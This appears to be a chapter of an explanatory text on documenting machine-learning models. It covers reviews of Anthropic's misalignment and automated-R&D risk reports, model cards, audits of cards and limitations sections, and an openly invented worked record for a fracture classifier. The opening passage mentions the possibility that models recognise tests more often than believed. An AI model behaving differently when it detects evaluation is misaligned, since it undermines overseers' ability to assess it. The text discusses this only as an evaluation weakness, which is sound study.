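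These judgements are compatible, because "the risk is low" and "this report shows that the risk is low" are separate claims. If a method would probably produce a low risk estimate whether or not the risk was low, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its result should hardly change anyone's mind. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason becomes weaker with each more capable model, while good evidence about safeguards might still apply to the next one.

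Anthropic grades its claims by likelihood. It calls severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and present in all situations "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims, each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak grounds can together provide strong support if they are independent, but they provide much less if they share a weakness. The report's limitations include one possible shared weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could affect more than one of the four claims.

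Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the limits of their review, which they call relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They say Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. These details help readers judge how much weight to give the agreement. Short summaries easily lose such distinctions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but "affirms" that the risk is low. This includes both the criticism and the agreement, although "affirms" is stronger than a best guess.

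METR had made a similar split judgement in the spring about whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accepts the conclusion of an earlier risk report but finds the report's evidence inadequate. Among other things, it objects to a survey because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

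The August report also includes wording that was accurate but told readers too little. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits 1.97, but it fits 1.3 equally well. "Probably a little under 2, and possibly more" would have been just as cautious and much more informative.

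## Writing the record

Even a carefully worded finding is of little use to someone who doesn't know which version of the model it describes or what else the model's makers tried. The makers therefore collect their findings in a *record*, a written account of what they checked and how, what they found, what they looked for but didn't find, and what they didn't check.

### Who reads it

At least three people are likely to use the record of the fracture classifier. The next developer will want to repeat the checks after changing the classifier, and needs the exact files, settings and edited X-rays. The head of an emergency department, who decides whether to use the classifier, may read for five minutes and needs to know what it is for, how badly it does in its weakest subgroup, and whether anyone has tried it on similar patients. An outside checker, such as a regulator, wants to know whether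 the makers could have misled themselves or others, and needs the dated predictions, the suspicions that were not confirmed, and an account of what the makers stood to gain.

The makers can open the record with two or three plain sentences on the model's intended use and the main findings, because pages of settings will put off the head of department. The checker needs more than a one-page summary, so the makers can keep the detailed settings in a separate file and name that file in the record.

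### The parts in order

1. *Model and data version.* A name is not enough, because developers often replace a file and keep its name. A checksum, a short code that software computes from a file, changes whenever the file does.
2. *Intended use.* This includes uses that the makers advise against. Which cues count as unintended depends on it.
3. *Suspected cues.* Each has the date on which the makers wrote down their prediction. If they thought of a cue only after seeing results, they state that.
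4. *Checks and settings.* Another person should be able to repeat the work, so "we edited the images" is too little. The makers describe what they painted over the tag, where they put the control patches and how many tests they ran. If they tried a check on planted cues, they give its detection rate.
5. *Findings.* Counts come with percentages and intervals, since "56%" could mean 28 of 50 or 560 of 1,000.
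6. *Findings of nothing.* Each names the cue, the number of cases and the largest effect that the check could easily have missed.
7. *What the makers did not check, and why.* "We had no data" and "we ran out of time" call for different responses from the next developer.
8. *Rival explanations.* For each, the makers give the evidence against it or the test that would settle it.
9. *Conditions under which the findings lapse.* Retraining is the obvious one.
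10. *Who did the work and what they stood to gain.* A developer whose employer sells the model may have done everything properly, but an outside checker can reasonably repeat that developer's most favourable results first.

### Model cards and their successors

This form goes back to the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed it in 2019. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) lists the parts of the model card template: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. *Factors* are properties that might affect performance, such as a patient's age or the type of camera. The quantitative analyses should cover these factors singly and in combination.

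Results for combinations of factors are especially useful for finding shortcuts. In the fracture example, the problem showed up only when the test set was split by tag and label together, not by tag alone. But when Toma and colleagues selected 48 long model cards from among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, 44 had no results for combinations.

The 2019 template also has no entry for suspected cues or for suspicions that testing did not support. Hugging Face's version has an optional "Model Examination" entry, where developers can describe work on how the model reaches its answers. A classifier's developers could put their record there, or a link to it.

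Later proposals add detail about testing. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results for general-purpose models. They object that a model card can list an ability without linking it to a particular test, scoring method and prompt. Their card gives these details for each result in a separate row, lists the languages tested, and has space for risk assessments by outsiders. They also want developers to provide a form for challenging a claim, name the team that will answer, publish a timetable, and correct the card if the challenge succeeds. A hospital that found the fracture classifier missing fractures could then report the problem to the named team.

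In one filled-in card for OLMo 2, an open language model, the row for outside risk assessments contains only "N.A." A reader can't tell whether nobody has assessed the model or the people who filled in the card could not find an assessment. "We found no outside assessment" would be clearer.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* how much a result can depend on settings that a short card leaves out. They had the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt and counted the answers that contained words from a list of stereotypes. The rate for the worst-affected group was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor whose limit was 5% would fail the model on the stories and pass it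 on the memos.

The pass is less certain than it looks. Each rate comes from 200 answers, so the Wilson interval for 4% is about 2% to 8%. It would probably be wider if it accounted for similarities between answers to related prompts. Reporting only "passed" would hide both this uncertainty and the choice of prompt.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a *Fairness Card* with eight mandatory fields:

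- the model and the system around it
- its intended use
- the harms considered
- the groups compared, including combinations
- the test procedure
- the measures and pass marks
- attempted remedies and their costs
- plans for monitoring and revision

Developers must justify their pass marks or set them in advance. They must also report how often the model refused to answer each group, because many audits discard refusals. The researchers concede that a developer could still choose prompts that make the model look good and disclose them in full. An outside checker would then at least know which other prompts to try.

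### What real cards contain

Three audits of model cards on Hugging Face give very different impressions. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of the cards it examined had no information on bias, risks and limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found something on bias and fairness in about 60% of cards, though only about 20% covered interpretability, or how the model reaches its answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-related content in 75%.

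| Audit | Cards | What counted | Share with something on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral | Information for the template's entry on bias, risks and limitations, as judged by four readers | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 models of many kinds | Any mention, even a superficial one | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open models | At least one word from a list about harmful bias | 37% |

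Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Kadasi and colleagues began with 1,207 models, and the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. The other 400 in their sample were hardly used, and many may have been exercises that nobody expected to document. The 96% figure comes from the cards of mostly obscure models of one kind, so it is a poor estimate for the models people rely on.

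The results also depend on the counting rules. A word search could count a card with the single sentence "this model may produce biased output" as a success, although that sentence would not help anyone decide whether to use the model. A simple search for headings is also unreliable because they vary too much. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for information about use.

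The audits also differ on whether popular models have better cards. Kadasi and colleagues found a fairly strong link between downloads and complete information, with a rank correlation of 0.62, while Chae and colleagues found almost none. Both results could be right, because the first sample ranges from heavily used models to ones that almost nobody downloads, while the second includes only widely used ones.

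Some of the gaps would stop a developer from using the model. For 23% of the sentiment models, Kadasi and colleagues could not work out which output meant "positive" and which "negative". About 60% of the cards gave no score. Of the models with a score, about 88% did worse when the researchers tested them on standard data of a similar kind. A model usually does worse on data from a new source, so this result does not show that the developers overstated performance, as the researchers claim. Almost none of the cards gave details of the test data, so nobody could repeat the original test to check. Naming the data version in the record would prevent this dispute.

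### Models that other people build on

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Chae and colleagues argue that current model cards are not enough for people who build on these models. Cards often include warnings about harmful output without describing what anyone tested or under what conditions the model failed. They also rarely mention whether a model was trained on other models' output, so developers cannot tell which behaviors it may have picked up from them.

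Even a complete card can't forbid any use of a model. Only 21% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, and such a policy may conflict with the licence. Qwen's developers, for example, publish a usage policy but release most of their models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants broad rights for any purpose. The policy does not appear in the models' cards.

Chae and colleagues propose a remedy in three parts:

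- a safety card that covers the model's origins, the sources of its safety training and its observed failures
- a standard policy on acceptable use
- a licence written for models, which includes that policy

The researchers expect objections about cost and about developers who describe their own work too favourably. They answer that the readers of these documents are technically skilled, and that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card, policy and licence have to be consistent. The second answer is weak because three documents by the same developer can be consistent and still omit the same fault. The researchers also recommend outside audits, which would address this problem more directly.

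For unintended features, the safety card is the most useful part of the remedy. A hospital that trains the fracture classifier further may unknowingly preserve its reliance on the tag. A use policy or licence would not help, because the hospital is not misusing anything. It needs to know that the tag was linked to the label in the original training data. Chae and colleagues have evidence that current documents are incomplete but, as they acknowledge, no one has yet tested whether their remedy would reduce harm.

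### Limitations that tell the reader something

A limitation is a weakness in how someone did the work that could affect the conclusions. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) draws on Lorelei Lingard and Christopher Watling's distinction between three ways of writing about limitations. Some authors confess, apologising for every flaw. Others mention a flaw only to dismiss it. The most helpful approach is to reflect, explaining what is uncertain and how that affects the results.

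Smith and colleagues developed a worksheet for reflecting on a study's limitations with the help of 30 researchers. Researchers using it first consider whether limitations could have come from unexpected trouble, their own choices, or constraints such as time. They then name the limitations from a list of seven types, including results that may not hold elsewhere and results that small changes would alter. For each limitation, they write down what they could have done instead, the advantages and drawbacks of that alternative, and what different readers need to know. The four researchers who tried a nearly final version on their own all felt better prepared to write, but this is little evidence that their readers were better informed.

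For the fracture classifier, the record might read: "We had only 50 untagged fractures, so our estimate of the classifier's accuracy on them runs from 42% to 69%. Another 150 would roughly halve that range. We did not ask other hospitals for them because we wanted to report the problem quickly." The reader learns why the estimate is imprecise, how imprecise it is and how to improve it.

Over half of the researchers in the study mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected, and one usually listed only three or four. A company that wants to sell a classifier has a similar reason to list few limitations.

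Requiring a limitations section gets more authors to write one, but doesn't necessarily make the section more useful. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify statements in 16,067 limitations sections from two leading conferences on language processing. Fewer than 10% of papers had the section before the conferences required it, and nearly all did afterwards. The typical section is about 140 words long and now covers about three kinds of limitation, up from roughly two in 2020, so each kind gets less space.

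In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that stated no limitation. In some of these, the authors proposed extending the work beyond A and B without admitting that they had tested only A and B. Thaeprasit and colleagues also describe two patterns that may soften an admission. In a "soft landing", the authors follow a limitation with future plans or a justification. Future plans made up 40.2% of the other statements directly after a limitation, compared with 32.8% if the order had been random. In a "preemptive buffer", the authors report a strong result just before the limitation. Such results made up 17.5% of the other statements directly before a limitation, compared with 11.8% by chance.

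These differences are modest, and readers can't infer a writer's motives from the order of sentences. A justification can also be informative, like the reason for not collecting more untagged fractures. Softening language does harm when it replaces the admission or makes it hard to find.

You can quickly spot a limitation included only as a formality by imagining it in the record of an unrelated model. "Performance may vary on other data" would still be true there, so it adds nothing, while "We have no X-rays of children" would not fit most other records.

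The researchers Smith and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to list things that nobody has tested. One wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit. Another feared that people would keep repeating speculative warnings, as they repeated advice to pregnant women for decades without evidence. The makers can meet both concerns by writing "we did not test X-rays of children" without guessing the result.

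### Drafts by language models

Developers often skip documentation because it takes time, but a language model can draft it in minutes. Toma and colleagues tested two ways of using one. In the first, Google's Gemini rearranged the 48 existing cards to fit the standard template. It was supposed to add nothing, but about 10% of the 1,440 entries contained invented or misread content. The entries for intended users and ethical considerations had the most problems, with 15 of the 48 cards affected in each case. The model tended to add groups such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" that the original card had not mentioned.

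In the second test, a newer version of Gemini wrote cards from scratch, using each model's files and any associated paper. A panel of language models, including the one that wrote the cards, checked all 48 and found no error in 26. The rest typically had one faulty entry. The researchers did not check these verdicts by hand, and the panel saw only the files that each card cited, so it could have missed contradictions with other files. About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and its cited source, often in a number. About 23% were guesses that the source did not support, such as a claim about a model's language skills based only on its name.

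Conflicting sources caused some of the errors. For a version of the speech recogniser Whisper, the draft listed 80 frequency channels, the number in the associated paper, but the model's settings file listed 128. Checking the draft against the paper alone would not have caught the error.

Omissions are harder to notice. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models draft model cards from research papers. The best model left out 21% of the entries a card should have contained, although judges rated the quality of its drafts at an average of 4.55 out of 5. Giving it more source material hardly helped. Drafts were weakest on ethics and maintenance, which papers seldom discuss. The true omission rate may be higher than 21%, because language models also wrote the reference cards, and the best drafting model had helped select the evidence for them. Zhang and colleagues advise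 treating such cards as drafts that people must review.

The makers can check a draft of their own record in this order:

1. Before reading it, the person who ran the checks lists the facts that must appear, including failed suspicions and untested cues. Anything missing from the draft is then easy to spot.
2. Someone compares every number with the original results and with the settings file of the version in question.
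3. Someone looks for a source for each sentence about intended users, ethics or the makers' reasons, and deletes those without one. Phrases such as "this suggests" often introduce a guess.
4. The makers write the entries on what they did not check and what they stood to gain themselves. The files seldom contain this information, so a language model would have to invent it.

### A filled-in record

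This is a complete record for the fracture classifier. It adds dates, a result for the side marker (the "L" or "R" on an X-ray) and details about people, all of them invented, like the other numbers.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Classifier 1.2, file of 2 March 2026. Test set of 1,000 X-rays, one per patient, from four hospitals; 500 show a fracture. |
| Intended use | Helping emergency doctors find fractures in new patients. We advise against using this version, because of the findings below. |
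| Suspected cues | Hospital's tag and side marker: on 9 March we predicted that painting out either would change more answers than painting out an equal patch elsewhere. Plaster casts: added on 30 March, after we had seen results. |
| Checks | We compared errors by tag and label. We filled the tag or side marker with the surrounding background, pasted in the tag, and painted out control patches away from the bone. We trained a linear probe for the tag on one layer, and on the same layer of an untrained copy. |
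| Findings | The classifier uses the tag. It found 441 of 450 tagged fractures (98%, 95% interval 96–99%) but 28 of 50 untagged ones (56%, 42–69%). Without a fracture, it was right on 441 of 450 untagged X-rays but 27 of 50 tagged ones (54%, 40–67%). Painting out the tag on the 450 tagged fractures cut correct answers from 441 to 261; the control patch cut them to 437. Pasting the tag into 450 X-rays without a fracture cut them from 441 to 252. |
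| Findings of nothing | Painting out the side marker on 300 X-rays changed no answers, so the true rate is probably below 1%. The probe was 97% accurate, but 94% on the untrained copy, so we conclude nothing from it about training. |
| Not checked | Plaster casts: no radiologist had time to help edit them. Other hospitals: we had no X-rays from them. |
| Rival explanations | Untagged fractures may be harder to see, but our edits left the bone unchanged. The classifier may respond to any printing in that corner; swapping in another hospital's tag would settle this. |
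| Findings lapse if | Anyone retrains the classifier, prepares the images differently or uses it elsewhere, or the hospital redesigns its tag. |
| People and interests | Two of the classifier's developers did the work. Their employer sells it and paid the radiologist who approved the edits. |

Three of these entries could easily have been worse. For their findings, the makers might have written, "The classifier reaches 93.7% accuracy, with some sensitivity to image artefacts." The figure is correct, but as an average it hides the missed fractures. "Some sensitivity" does not give the size of the effect. A hospital would not guess that "image artefacts" means a printed tag, which it could look for on its own X-rays in a minute.

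They might have reported their null results as "We found no other biases." A reader could not tell from this how many other cues they had tested, or on how many X-rays. The sentence also seems to rule out a bias from plaster casts, which nobody tested.

In the entry on what they did not check, the makers might have written, "As with all AI systems, results may vary in other settings. We plan to study more hospitals." The first sentence would fit any model. In the second, they offer a reassuring plan without first admitting that they have no results from other hospitals. They again leave out casts, although a classifier that relies on casts would fail on the newly arrived patients it is meant for.

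### Keeping it up to date

According to Mamirov and colleagues, developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes. An old record can be worse than none, because readers may assume it describes the version they have. Developers can avoid this by deciding in advance which changes require which checks.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the same data | Comparison of errors by subgroup, input edits, and any check inside the network on which the findings depend |
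| New training data | The list of suspected cues, then everything above |
| Different image preparation, such as shrinking images further | Comparison of errors and input edits |
| A new hospital | The list of cues, then the comparison and edits on X-rays from that hospital |
| A new use | The judgement of which cues are unintended, then the checks for any cue whose status has changed |
| A redesigned tag | Input edits with the new tag |

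The makers need to repeat the full check after retraining, even if the data stay the same, because a new random seed can change what a network relies on. The repeat takes much less work because they already have the edited X-rays and only need to run the new classifier on them. But if they keep adjusting the classifier until it does well on those images, the result will be too favourable, so they should set some edited X-rays aside for testing the final version.

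A finding can mean something different when a model is put to a new use, even if the numbers stay the same. For example, a heart classifier's response to a patient's age can be a fault in one use and acceptable in another.

Sometimes the classifier stays the same while its surroundings change. The hospital might start printing its tag on every X-ray, which would produce more false alarms. So the makers should set a date to compare errors again on recent X-rays, even if they know of no change. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend running the same tests after each update and publishing the differences.

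Chae and colleagues warn that safety information can become separated from a model as people modify and reshare it. If the record includes a checksum of the model file, anyone who receives both can check whether they match. The makers should also keep the old record when they publish a new one, because a hospital may still be running the older version.
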